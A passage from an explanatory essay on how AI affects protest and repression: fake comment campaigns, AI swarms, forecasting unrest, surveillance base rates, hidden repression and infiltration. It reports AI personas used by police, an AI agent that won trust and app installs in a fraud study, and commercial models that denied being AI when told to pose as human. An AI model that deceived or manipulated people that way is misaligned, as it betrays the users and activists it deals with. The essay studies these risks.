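| 1% | 25 | 86% |
| 10% | 5.0 | 56% |
| 40% | 1.7 | 30% |

This happens whenever the observer thinks somebody might have sent fake messages, even if he never finds one.

A quiet inbox is as informative as before, because fakes can only add messages. If 100,000 messages fail to arrive, his estimate falls to about 11 percent whatever f is. Easy faking therefore does the most harm to people who need to show that there are many of them.

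### Invented crowds

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, invited comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that 18 million were fake, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. One college student, who supported the rule, apparently submitted 7.7 million of them.

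Another 8.5 million came from a campaign for repeal funded by the broadband industry. Common Dreams (2021) puts the campaign's budget at 4.2 million dollars, or about 50 cents per fake comment. The industry had hired marketing firms to recruit real supporters with gift cards and prizes, but nearly all the firms made up the responses. The investigators concluded that many of these comments gave the FCC "cover" for the repeal.

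Officials sometimes catch fake responses. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) describes a University of Edinburgh study of a 2023 British consultation on vaping. The health department judged 76 percent of the 118,756 responses to be fraudulent, and almost all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the valid responses, 79.6 percent supported the plans. If every fake response opposed them, support across all responses would have been about 19 percent.

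It is harder to show that a fake crowd changed a decision. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality regulator rejected fees on gas heaters by 7 votes to 5, after receiving more than 20,000 emails against them. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for public campaigns. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, but only five replied, and three of those knew nothing about their message. CiviClick's founder denies using AI in this campaign. The board also faced a threat of legal action from a federal prosecutor and open opposition from businesses and residents, so the emails may not have decided the vote.

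Until September 2026, one person could fake a crowd on the website Regulations.gov with a single comment. Anyone who attached a file to a comment could enter the number of people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad tested this and raised one total from 310 to over a million (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, when the true number was about 164,000. American agencies have no legal duty to consider how many comments they receive, so inflated totals matter mainly when officials or reporters treat them as a measure of public opinion.

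### AI swarms

AI may matter more for making fake crowds harder to detect than for making them cheaper, since people could already fake a crowd for 50 cents or less per participant. Investigators usually find fake accounts by looking for identical text or suspiciously similar timing, but a language model can give every account its own style, history and schedule.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Such a swarm could join many separate communities and make an opinion look popular in all of them at once, an effect they call "synthetic consensus". They also expect attackers to train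 swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements.

The threat from swarms of AI-run accounts is mostly a forecast, and earlier influence operations had little measurable success. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits of human operators, but nobody has yet shown that a swarm can increase or reduce turnout at a protest.

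The best-documented recent case of fake calls for revolt was small. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in October 2025 that more than 50 fake accounts on X had used AI-generated material to urge Iranians to rise up. Few real users seem to have engaged with them. Such accounts can also harm the cause they claim to support, because exposing them gives a government a better excuse to ignore real dissidents.

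### Real crowds that people dismiss

In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of the crowd at her Detroit airport rally. Thousands of people had attended, and news organizations had filmed them. Convincing fakes make it easier to deny real evidence, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

Political scientists measured this benefit in five online experiments with 15,287 Americans. Participants saw a real story about an embarrassing statement by one of four politicians. Some then read a reply, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story misinformation. In the two main experiments, the reply raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations among participants who had read the story as text. In the first main experiment, the share who said they would not support him fell from 44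 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. Another experiment found that a fact-check could remove the benefit.

The denial mostly failed when participants had watched the statement on video. However, the main experiments took place in 2021 and 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may offer less protection now. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reviews research in which people distinguished real from AI-generated material only slightly better than chance.

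Unlike an embarrassing remark, a rally has thousands of witnesses, many with their own recordings. A false claim that the crowd was faked should therefore work best on people who don't know anyone who went. In a country with censorship, that could be most of the population.

### Who loses more

Rulers also fill stadiums, collect signatures and publish approval ratings. But citizens have long had reason to doubt these, since a civil servant may attend a rally because his boss told him to. In terms of the Bayes example, f was already high for the ruler's crowds, so AI can make them only a little less credible. The exception is a ruler who really is popular and now finds it harder to prove.

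Challengers have more to lose from fake participants because they often need people to believe in their numbers before anyone will act. Suppose someone will join a movement only if he is at least 50 percent sure that discontent is high. In the example, he joins when fakes are impossible and stays home when there is a 40 percent chance of them. The ruler only has to make him doubt the numbers, not persuade him that people are content, at least where people start out expecting others to be passive.

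Fakes could also mislead the ruler. The leader in Lohmann's model learns from protests when to change course. A leader who cannot tell real anger from automated anger may give in to a fake campaign or ignore a real one. His officials might also use fake accounts to make their districts look loyal. But he can often check in ways that the public cannot, for example by demanding login records from a platform or sending police to look. He could then know that a movement is real while most citizens still doubt it. Challengers therefore probably lose more than rulers do when online numbers can be faked.

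### Signals that are harder to fake

People in a square can see that the crowd is real, but being there exposes them to cameras and police violence. Everyone else needs a count from someone without a stake in the result. Counters often multiply a crowd's area by its density. A square of 20,000 square meters holds 20,000 people at one per square meter and 80,000 at four, so even an honest count can be far off. Chenoweth's team estimated that between 2 million and 4.8 million people joined the "No Kings" protests against Trump on June 14, 2025 (Harvard Kennedy School, 2025). Counters need photographs or observers on the ground, and a government can ban both. The photographs may also help police identify marchers.

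Real crowds may also mean less than they did. In Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), Chenoweth observes that demonstrations convey less urgency now that digital tools make it easier to bring out thousands of people. Strikes and boycotts often weaken a regime more than demonstrations do. Strikers give up their wages, and passengers can tell that the trains have stopped without trusting a photograph. However, the employer knows exactly who didn't come to work.

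Boycotts are harder to trace to individuals. So is banging pots and pans at home, a Latin American form of protest that neighbors can hear for themselves. But because these methods are safer, they are also weaker evidence of how much people care. The Leipzig marches were convincing partly because people took a serious risk to attend.

Verified signatures are hard to fake in large numbers, but they give the government a list of its opponents. After Venezuelans signed petitions for a vote to recall President Hugo Chávez, a pro-government legislator published their names online, and many signers said they lost public jobs or could not get them.

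Proof of personhood is meant to avoid such lists by letting people show that they are real and unique humans without giving their names. In a typical design, an organization checks each person once, perhaps with an identity document or an eye scan, and issues a digital credential. When someone signs a petition, cryptography confirms that the signer holds a valid credential and has not already signed, without revealing which credential it is.

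Schroeder and colleagues support verified but anonymous posting, but they point out that millions of people online lack identification, that biometric checks create privacy risks and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They also warn that real-name rules would endanger dissidents. In an autocracy, a government that controlled the organization issuing the credentials could refuse them to opponents and invent supporters. Even a perfect system would only count people, and because signing would still take one click, the count would show little about what they would risk.

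Where officials count votes honestly, an election is a better measure of support than a march, and some organizers have started to treat it that way. The fourth "No Kings" day, in October 2026, was much smaller than the first three, but *A quieter No Kings Day sends protesters to the polls* (Froomkin, 2026) reports that organizers had designed it to produce early votes instead of large crowds. They said early voting was up 51 percent on 2022 in zip codes with an event, compared with about 32 percent nationally. The events may not have caused the difference, since organizers probably chose places where people were already eager to vote. Still, anyone judging the movement only by its crowds would have thought it was collapsing.

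### The 3.5 percent claim

The best-known claim about crowd size is that no government has withstood a movement whose peak event drew 3.5 percent of the population. Chenoweth presented it in a 2013 talk, and many activists now treat it as a target. In the United States, 3.5 percent is nearly 12 million people. The protests there in June 2025 drew between 0.6 and 1.4 percent of the population.

In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024), Chenoweth is more cautious than many who cite the figure, and describes it as a rule of thumb based on past movements, not a law. Bahrain's movement of 2011 to 2014 failed even though more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak, and Harvard Magazine lists Brunei as a second exception. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 percent. Organization, momentum and leadership probably matter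 about as much as size, and movements often need them to grow that large.

The encyclopedia article *3.5% rule* reports Alexei Anisin's criticism that the rule's original dataset left out failed nonviolent uprisings, which would make large peaceful movements look more successful than they were. Chenoweth and Christopher Wiley Shay have since expanded and corrected the dataset.

When 3.5 percent of a population joined a dangerous protest in the past, many more people probably agreed with them but were too afraid or too busy to come. Lohmann's model suggests that if software makes attendance easier, or if organizers focus on reaching that number, the same turnout may have much less support behind it. Chenoweth similarly warns that reaching the threshold without building broader public support does not guarantee success.

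## Can unrest be predicted and stopped before it starts?

Kuran's theory of preference falsification predicts that revolutions will keep taking the world by surprise. He made this claim in *Now out of Never* and wrote that a model that accurately forecast future revolutions would refute it. He defended the claim again in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995). Rulers have an obvious interest in forecasting revolutions, and AI gives them more data and better tools to try.

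Kuran thinks nobody can tell in advance which event will start a cascade. In Mounk's interview *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, he points out that dozens of people had set themselves on fire in protest before Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian street vendor whose self-immolation set off the Arab uprisings. The earlier cases led to nothing, but someone filmed Bouazizi's and the video spread. Inequality and religious repression help explain why people have grievances to hide, but many countries with both never have a revolution.

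Participants in unrest may not know in advance what they will do. Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, found that people in the Iranian Revolution acted largely on guesses about what others would do. These guesses changed quickly, in ways that neither participants nor observers could predict. Software that scans people's messages cannot detect decisions they have not yet made.

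A government could still find forecasts useful even if Kuran is right. It may want to know where unrest is likely, when it will break out, or who will lead it. These are very different tasks, so the police can't use a list of troubled provinces to decide whom to arrest or when.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Kuran (1989) noted that announcing a high potential for revolution might start one, or might lead the government to prevent it. Endnotes' *On Occasion of the tenth anniversary of the Arab uprisings of 2011* argues that predictable revolutions would never happen, because governments would immediately use the predictions. This makes Kuran's claim hard to test, because if a secret police force forecast an uprising and stopped it, outsiders would see only a quiet country.

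### What forecasting systems have managed

Early systems tried to predict where unrest would happen. ICEWS, an American early warning system, typically forecast insurgencies, rebellions and political crises by country and month. EMBERS, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA funded, was meant to be much more specific. From November 2012 it analyzed news, blogs, tweets, food prices and exchange rates in ten Latin American countries and issued about 40 warnings a day. Each warning gave a date, a city, the group expected to protest and its reason.

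An outside organization, MITRE, scored these warnings against protests that newspapers later reported. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, give the targets and results for the project's 36th month:

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead time | 7 days | 9.76 days |
| Quality of matched warnings, from 0 to 4 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Share of protests that a warning matched | 80% | 79% |
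| Share of warnings that matched a protest | 80% | 87% |

These results look better than they are, because the basic rules allowed a warning to match any protest in the same country within seven days of the predicted date. Naming the wrong city only lowered the quality score. With hundreds of protests a month across the region, some warnings would have matched one by chance. The rules also measured lead time up to the day a newspaper reported the protest, which could be later than the protest itself.

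Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014) offer a more informative test in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*, comparing EMBERS with a model that just projected the previous three months' protest rate forward. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher on quality, or 1.0 points higher when a forecast also had to be within 300 kilometers of the event to count as a match. Its advantage was nearly 0.5 points during major uprisings, but the simple model did about as well in ordinary months.

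Much of EMBERS's forecasting relied on announcements of planned events. One component searched for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date, and it produced about 68 percent of the system's warnings during Brazil's mass protests of June 2013. EMBERS missed the start of those protests, which began over a small rise in bus fares, but it forecast their growth and spread to other cities once they were under way.

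Better language software would fix some of EMBERS's failures. The system predicted a nationwide protest in Mexico for December 1, 2014, but missed the individual cities and the size of the turnout. Protesters wrote the date, the anniversary of the president's inauguration, as "#1Dmx", which EMBERS did not recognize as a date. A current language model would probably recognize it. The fare protests were harder to predict because a forecaster would have had to know that this fare increase would set off a national movement when others had not. Muthiah and colleagues think it may be impossible to forecast how the rarest upheavals begin, though models should be able to follow them once they have started.

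*From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026) describes similar evidence from Egypt. Weber and colleagues studied Twitter during the Arab Spring and found that an increase in messages explicitly anticipating a future protest helped to predict one, but the general volume of political activity did not.

More recent systems have better methods but mostly attempt similar tasks. Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run VIEWS, which forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, for countries and for smaller areas within them. Recent violence is one of the best predictors of such deaths, and a peaceful uprising would not appear in the figures. *From Seasonality to Semantics* presents a system for forecasting roadblocks in Bolivia. According to the paper, current systems tend to use statistical models for regular patterns and language software only for what those patterns don't explain.

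Researchers have also tested language models as forecasters. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) gives them 60 days of evidence about a conflict and asks whether deaths in the next two weeks will exceed 130 percent of the baseline. Its main test has 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, all of which already had armed conflicts. Violence escalated in 21 percent of the cases, so a forecaster who always answered no would be right 79 percent of the time.

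None of these systems has been shown to predict the onset of an uprising in a quiet dictatorship, which is what Kuran's claim is about. They mainly forecast protests that people have announced, protests that recur, or violence that has already begun. This may be partly because there are too few examples of uprisings. EMBERS had hundreds of protests a month to learn from, while revolutions are so rare that it would take decades to show that even a good model works.

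### Ten organizers in a million people

Picking out future leaders is a different problem because so few people become leaders. The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait a detection system is looking for. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine software that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. Suppose those ten are organizers. The software's sensitivity is the share of organizers it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else it doesn't flag.

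If both are 99 percent, it will flag about 9.9 of the ten organizers. It will also flag 1 percent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000 innocents. Only one flagged person in a thousand is an organizer. If sensitivity stays at 99 percent, the result depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are organizers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
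| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 9% |
| 99.999% | 10 | 50% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian base their "calibration dilemma" on this problem. Any such system needs a cutoff for how suspicious someone must look before the police act. A low cutoff catches more organizers but also more innocent people, who may turn against the government, while a high cutoff misses real opponents. They argue that better AI cannot remove this trade-off, and that "no amount of processing power" can change the arithmetic of rare events.

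The arithmetic correctly gives the number of false alarms at a given level of accuracy, but it doesn't set a limit on accuracy. At 99.999 percent specificity, only ten people would be falsely flagged. A trade-off remains as long as some innocent people look more suspicious than some organizers, but it could become small enough for a ruler to tolerate. Whether better AI can escape the dilemma in practice therefore depends on how accurate it can get.

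There are good reasons to doubt that the software can get that accurate. Organizers hide their plans, some of next year's leaders have no plans yet, and there are very few known organizers to train the software on. A government would struggle even to check whether the software had reached 99.999 percent accuracy, meaning one false alarm per 100,000 innocent people. It would need to test the software on several hundred thousand people known to be harmless, and preference falsification makes it hard to establish who is harmless.

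However, the police can run a second check before acting. If it is also 99 percent accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it reduces the 10,000 innocent people to about 100 and still keeps, on average, 9.8 of the ten organizers. In reality the mistakes would overlap, so repeated checks will help less than in this calculation. A labor lawyer with an activist sister, for example, will probably look suspicious in every database.

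Checking the files by hand also takes less work than the size of the list implies. At two hours per person, 10,000 files take 20,000 hours, or about ten officers working for a year. In a country of 1.4 billion, the same error rates would produce 14 million false alarms and occupy 14,000 officers for a year. That is a lot of work, but a large police state could spare the officers, and AI could do the first reading.

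The political damage then depends on what happens to the people on the list. A person never learns that an officer read his file and closed it, but he and his relatives know if he spends a month in detention. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to tighten controls, provoke anger and then suddenly loosen the controls, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". This seems most likely when the mistakes affect people whose support the ruler needs.

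Xinjiang is a counterexample. Carrozza and colleagues describe how China has combined biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to control the Uyghur population there. A government willing to treat much of a minority as suspect can set a very low cutoff for flagging people and accept the false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian also grant that AI works well when the police already have a suspect and need to identify him. Their argument is strongest against software that searches a whole population for unknown opponents.

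### What fear does to the data

All of this assumes that the software stays as accurate after people learn about it. Eddie Yang's work on censorship software, which Roberts described to Truex, suggests it will not. Self-censorship leaves the software little to learn from, a problem Yang calls the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* reproduces his abstract, which reports that AI censored less accurately the more censorship and repression there had already been. Its accuracy dropped further during crises, and adding data did not easily solve this.

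Yang tested whether software could recognize posts to censor, which is easier than predicting who will lead a protest because the censor can examine the post itself. In the earlier example, if seven of the ten organizers stop writing or doing anything that sets them apart, the software can find at most three of them, and it still flags 10,000 innocent people.

Yang also found an exception, since material from free countries can improve an autocracy's censorship software. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), he warns that autocracies have an advantage because they collect valuable data from democracies. A model trained on foreign criticism of governments can learn to recognize dissent, including phrases that few people in the autocracy dare to write, but it still can't learn what people who stay silent think.

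Wintrobe argued that repression leaves a dictator less secure because it hides discontent from him. In the model in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026), heavy repression also makes his popularity unclear to the opposition. A ruler who cannot predict an uprising may therefore be safer than he feels, if potential rebels are just as unsure how much support they have.

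People who know what the software looks for can also change their behavior. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the police treat certain words and contacts as warning signs, activists will use other words and meet without their phones. Movements and purchases are harder to fake than opinions, and a phone left at home every Thursday evening may look suspicious. But many innocent people leave their phones at home, so treating this as a warning sign could produce more false alarms.

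Officials distort the data. A local official has a motive to suppress alerts if superiors want stability and to exaggerate them if superiors want vigilance. If reports pass through four levels of government and each level removes a fifth of the incidents it receives, the capital hears about only 41 percent of them (0.8⁴). Companies that sell the software may also exaggerate how well it works, and a precise-looking score can make leaders more confident in bad information.

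Acting on predictions damages the data further. If the police detain someone because the software flagged him as a future organizer, nobody finds out whether he would have organized anything. A quiet week after an arrest looks like a success, so the software and the officers who rely on it can be wrong for years without anyone noticing.

### Acting without a good forecast

Preemptive repression means arresting, intimidating or obstructing people before a protest. It can be worthwhile for a government even when forecasts are poor. Suppose that detaining the government's 50 best-known critics for a week would certainly prevent a protest, and that the protest would cost the government 100 times as much as the detentions. Detaining them is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a protest is above 1 percent. If AI lowers the cost of finding and detaining people, detention becomes worthwhile at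 an even smaller chance.

Police often know in advance when protests are likely. Truex has studied how Chinese authorities detain known dissidents before politically sensitive dates. They don't need software for this, because they already have the names and know when dates like June 4 fall. This avoids most of the base-rate problem, but it works only against people who are already known and on dates that everyone expects. The protests of November 2022 were harder to anticipate because they followed a fire.

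Early arrests also make a ruler depend on the people who carry them out. In *Preventive Repression* (2019), Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski model a ruler and the security agents who stop opponents from organizing. The agents can abuse their position through corruption that takes nothing from the ruler, or they can use their political influence to take a share of what he gains from power. Surprisingly, the ruler in the model is more likely to survive when the agents can abuse their position only through political influence.

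A forecast could also lead a ruler to make concessions. Muthiah and colleagues suggest that if a government addresses a grievance in time, the organizers may cancel their protest. They also think such systems could help some dictatorships move toward democracy, since rulers who know what citizens really feel may be more willing to negotiate. That is possible, but a ruler who learns of discontent early also has more time to arrest people.

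### Repression that nobody sees

Hidden arrests leave the public to guess what has happened. In the model of *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, silence makes people think activists are less likely to have organized, but how much less depends on how often the government represses in secret. Let γ be the chance that activists organize, and h the chance that the government secretly represses them if they do. After hearing nothing, a citizen puts the chance that activists have organized at

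γh / (γh + 1 − γ).

Suppose γ is 50 percent. If h is 10 percent, silence lowers a citizen's estimate from 50 to about 9 percent. If h is 80 percent, silence lowers it only to about 44 percent. The more a government hides, the less its silence reassures citizens, which makes secrecy less effective.

Even so, governments in the model repress more in total, but less openly, when repression becomes easier to hide. A country can therefore look more tolerant while becoming more repressive. If AI makes hidden repression easier, counts of arrests and beatings could fall for this reason.

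The paper looks for this pattern in Brazil under military rule from 1964 to 1979. Political killings, which the regime hid, tended to be more common in years when it openly banned a smaller share of the books submitted for approval. The correlation is −0.45, statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. This is weak support, because there are at most sixteen years of data and book bans stand in for all open repression.

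The paper also estimates total repression in Russia, both hidden and open, and finds that it stayed near its maximum from 2020 to 2025. The estimate depends partly on how much public approval of the opposition falls after open repression. If approval falls from 30 to 28 percent in a month, the formula gives at least 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the amount of open repression. Small monthly changes in a poll can therefore push the estimate near the maximum. The polling firm also has ties to the Russian government, so the finding is weak evidence of how much repression Russia hid.

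### The red codes in Henan

A government may need little prediction to head off a protest. In 2022, depositors of frozen rural banks in Henan planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, and officials turned their health codes red. The city's disciplinary authorities later said that this was done to 1,317 depositors, and they punished five officials.

Officials knew from the depositors' plans where and when the protest would take place, and from the bank records who had a reason to come. If a fifth of the people who received red codes meant to protest, officials would have been right about one person in five, compared with one in a thousand for the software that scanned a million people. They needed only a list and the power to turn people's codes red, without any artificial intelligence.

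Anastasopoulos and Lian use the episode to show how a system of automatic cutoffs can damage a government's legitimacy. But officials gave the depositors red codes for a reason unrelated to infection. No software had mistaken them for infected people, so the episode isn't evidence for the calibration dilemma. It is better evidence for the problem of distorted data, since afterwards a red code no longer reliably meant a risk of infection.

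The health code also let officials disguise repression as disease control. The disguise failed because the codes turned red for so many people who had the same problem with the same banks and could tell each other about it. Depositors protested in Zhengzhou in July anyway, and the protest ended in violence. Regulators soon began to repay depositors with smaller accounts.

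## Can opposition groups keep trust when AI can impersonate members?

The Henan depositors all had the same reason to protest, but most opposition groups have to admit people whose motives they can't check, some of whom may work for the police. AI could make infiltration much easier, because software can now chat for weeks as an invented person or imitate a real person's voice.

### What infiltrators do besides listen

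Infiltrators collect information, but they can also change a group by persuading its members or setting them against one another. In *Authoritarian Institutional Infiltration*, Nalepa and Pop-Eleches (2019) present a theory of when this works, as a set of hypotheses rather than a formal model. They expect infiltration to be easiest where members don't know each other and leaders are weak or new. If members discover the agents, they may trust the group less or leave it. If the agents go undetected, members stay, but the group becomes worse at encouraging resistance.

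Their test case is the Catholic Church in communist Poland, where the government planned to recruit about 1,000 priests, a tenth of the clergy. The government was most successful in areas resettled after the Second World War, where parishioners were often strangers to one another. The published version, *Authoritarian Infiltration of Organizations* (2022), uses surveys from 1985 to 1989 and concludes that infiltration weakened the Church's influence on the political attitudes of frequent churchgoers. This link is hard to establish, even though the researchers tested several other explanations, because the main recruitment campaign had ended about thirty years before the surveys and resettled areas differed from the rest of Poland in many ways.

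Infiltration can also damage trust among people who never join a group. In the 1980s the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 142,000 informers, or 0.84 percent of the population. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbors and colleagues. Each Stasi district office chose its own methods, so the number of informers differed across district borders. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) compared neighboring counties on either side of these borders, and used the level of spying in the rest of each district to isolate differences that came from district policy.

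A one-standard-deviation increase in the density of informers lowered trust in strangers by about 0.1 standard deviations in surveys from 2003 and 2008. It also made people 4.5 percentage points less likely to say they would vote. Turnout was already lower in heavily spied-on counties in 1990, which suggests that the spying itself did more damage than later revelations about it. The result depends on the method, since a simple comparison of all counties shows slightly more trust in strangers in places with more informers. The damage also did not prevent the mass marches of 1989.

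Police can also spread suspicion without infiltrating a group. Between 1956 and 1971, the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a series of covert programs to disrupt domestic political groups. Agents sent anonymous letters meant to break up marriages, encouraged gang warfare, and falsely labeled members of a violent group as police informers. A group that already expects informers may expel or even harm a loyal member because of a forged letter.

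Provocateurs push a group into acts that will ruin it, but those acts can endanger the ruler too. Yevno Azef led the terrorist wing of Russia's Socialist Revolutionary party while the Okhrana, the tsar's secret police, paid him to inform on it. He betrayed many comrades, but in 1904 he also helped organize the assassination of the interior minister, who was in charge of the police. Wraga (1950) reports in *The 'Trust' the History of a Soviet Provocation Operation* that when other revolutionaries accused Azef, his deputy Boris Savinkov said he would sooner suspect his own brother.

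### The Trust

Savinkov later fell victim to a state that ran its own opposition. In the early 1920s the Soviet secret police offered Russian exiles an alliance with a monarchist underground code-named the Trust. Roth (2025) warns in *The Trust* that no two accounts of the operation agree, and historians still dispute whether the police invented this underground or took over a real one.

Its envoy, Alexander Yakushev, was a genuine monarchist whom the police had forced to cooperate. He told the exiles that secret opponents of communism were gradually taking control of the Soviet state, and that they should therefore leave any action inside Russia, especially terrorism, to his organization. Exiles who believed him had a reason to wait, and they told him their plans.

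The police used a different fake group for Savinkov, who was not a monarchist. The group invited him to lead an uprising, and the police arrested him almost as soon as he crossed the border in August 1924. The British agent Sidney Reilly, who had warned Savinkov not to go, accepted an invitation from the Trust a year later and never returned.

Some exiles doubted Yakushev from the start. One adviser to the exiled general Pyotr Wrangel found his story too well rehearsed for a man who had supposedly lived under Soviet rule for years. Another skeptic, N. N. Bunakov, changed his mind after Yakushev got Bunakov's brother out of Russia. The rescue looked like strong evidence of good faith, since a real underground would have had to risk lives to carry it out. But the secret police controlled the border, so they could arrange it at little risk.

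Goble (2025), in *The Trust Lives! Moscow Uses Early Soviet Cheka Operations as Model*, argues that Moscow gained most when the Trust operation was exposed in 1927, because the exposure discredited everyone who had believed in it. He thinks Russia now uses similar methods against exiles. That is plausible, but he also says many of the groups he has in mind admit to working with the government, which makes them quite different from the Trust.

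### The arithmetic of suspicion

Suppose a share p of the people who apply to join a movement are informers, and a group admits n applicants without being able to tell which. The chance that it contains at least one informer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Group size | 0.84% are informers | 2% are informers | 10% are informers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 10% | 41% |
| 30 | 22% | 45% | 96% |
| 100 | 57% | 87% | over 99% |

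The 0.84 percent column uses the Stasi's share of the whole population. The share in opposition groups was probably higher, because those groups interest the police most. Even 10 percent is realistic for a targeted organization. A former intelligence official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Past of spying haunts Poland's church* estimated that about 15 percent of Polish clerics had collaborated.

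These numbers give groups a reason to organize in small cells. If 2 percent of a 300-person movement, or six people, are informers and everybody knows everybody, the informers can name all 300. If the movement instead splits into 60 cells of five, and people know only their own cell, about six cells will contain an informer and the police will learn of roughly 29 people.

But the cells then struggle to act together. Suppose each cell passes messages to two others, and each handover fails 10 percent of the time. The last cells to hear, almost half of the total, are five handovers from the start, so a message reaches each of them only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Each handover also requires someone in one cell to know someone in another, which gives an informer a way to reach the other cell. And a person who will march only if thousands of others do learns little about what those others will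 do from four close comrades. This is the weakness of strong links that Chwe studied.

A movement that plans in public has less to fear, because a spy learns little at a meeting that anyone can attend. Evidence from Poland partly supports this. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* originally reported that communities with more secret police officers had more protests but less sabotage, which has to be secret. In a correction (Hager and Krakowski, 2024), the estimated effect on protests in one important model falls by about three quarters and is no longer statistically significant, but the reduction in sabotage remains. So secret police may hinder secret acts more than open ones, although it is doubtful that they increase protest.

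Suspicion could even lead some people to protest, because public defiance is a way to prove their loyalty. One Polish dissident went on a public hunger strike to counter suspicions that he was a spy.

### What AI changes

A human infiltrator needs training, a cover story and months of patience, and risks exposure at each meeting. With software, the police can keep up many conversations at once under invented identities, and they lose little if a group discovers one of them.

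AI could greatly increase the share of infiltrators among a movement's applicants. If 980 genuine people apply and the police send 20 agents, 2 percent of applicants are informers. If the same officers use software to run 109 false identities, the share rises to 10 percent, and a group of 30 is almost certain to include at least one false identity.

However, AI can replace only some informers. *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports*, from a US Senate inquiry of the 1970s, distinguishes informants whom the FBI placed in a group from existing members whom it "turned". Software can play a newcomer in an online group, but it cannot become a colleague of ten years, as a Stasi informer could. It may briefly pass for that colleague with a cloned voice or a stolen account. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about 25 million dollars after a video call with faked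 versions of colleagues. There seems to be no public case of police impersonating members of a protest movement this way.

Police have bought AI personas, though. In 2025, 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* described Overwatch, which the New York company Massive Blue sells to American police departments near the Mexican border. Its AI personas talk to suspects by text message and on social media. The suspected targets included human traffickers, but also "college protesters" and "radicalized" activists. Pinal County, Arizona, had a contract worth $360,000, according to *Police Use AI Bots to Pose as Trafficking Victims Online*.

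One of Overwatch's AI personas was an "external recruiter for protests", according to Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI Personas Go Undercover for Cops Online*. A recruiter might do more than listen, but the reports don't establish that police used this persona or that it encouraged anyone to break the law. As of summer 2024, Overwatch had led to no known arrests. The case is good evidence that police are willing to pay for AI infiltrators, but much weaker evidence that the infiltrators are effective.

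### Can people tell?

The best evidence on long conversations comes from research on fraud. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people to text two strangers for a week. One was a trained human and the other an AI agent, but the participants thought both were human. They trusted the AI more. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten people (46 percent) did so for the AI, and about four (18 percent) did so for the human.

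This is a small study, and the two partners recommended different apps, which could explain part of the gap. Installing an app is also much less risky than sharing plans for an illegal protest. But the AI models were from early 2025, so current ones would probably be more convincing.

Some participants had doubts, usually because their partner seemed to know so much. One asked their partner about using AI and believed the denial. Yakushev's story similarly seemed too polished to some exiles and convincing to others. Asking directly is no protection. When Gressel and colleagues instructed three commercial models to play a human and then asked whether they were AI, none of the answers disclosed that they were.

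After learning that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It may also mean that people can recognize AI when they are looking for it and have a human to compare it with. An activist group would have less help, because it wouldn't know whether any of its members were AI, or how many.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations. In one division of about 300 staff, 87 percent made the first contact with victims and built their trust. Senior staff then took over and extracted the money. Police might divide the work similarly, using software to gain opposition members' trust and sending in an officer once someone mentions a plan.

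### Ways to check, and what they cost

Meeting in person is the simplest defense against AI impersonation, but it takes time, limits a group to people who can travel, and exposes them to cameras. It also doesn't stop human informers, but it does force the police to go back to using trained people, who are few and expensive.

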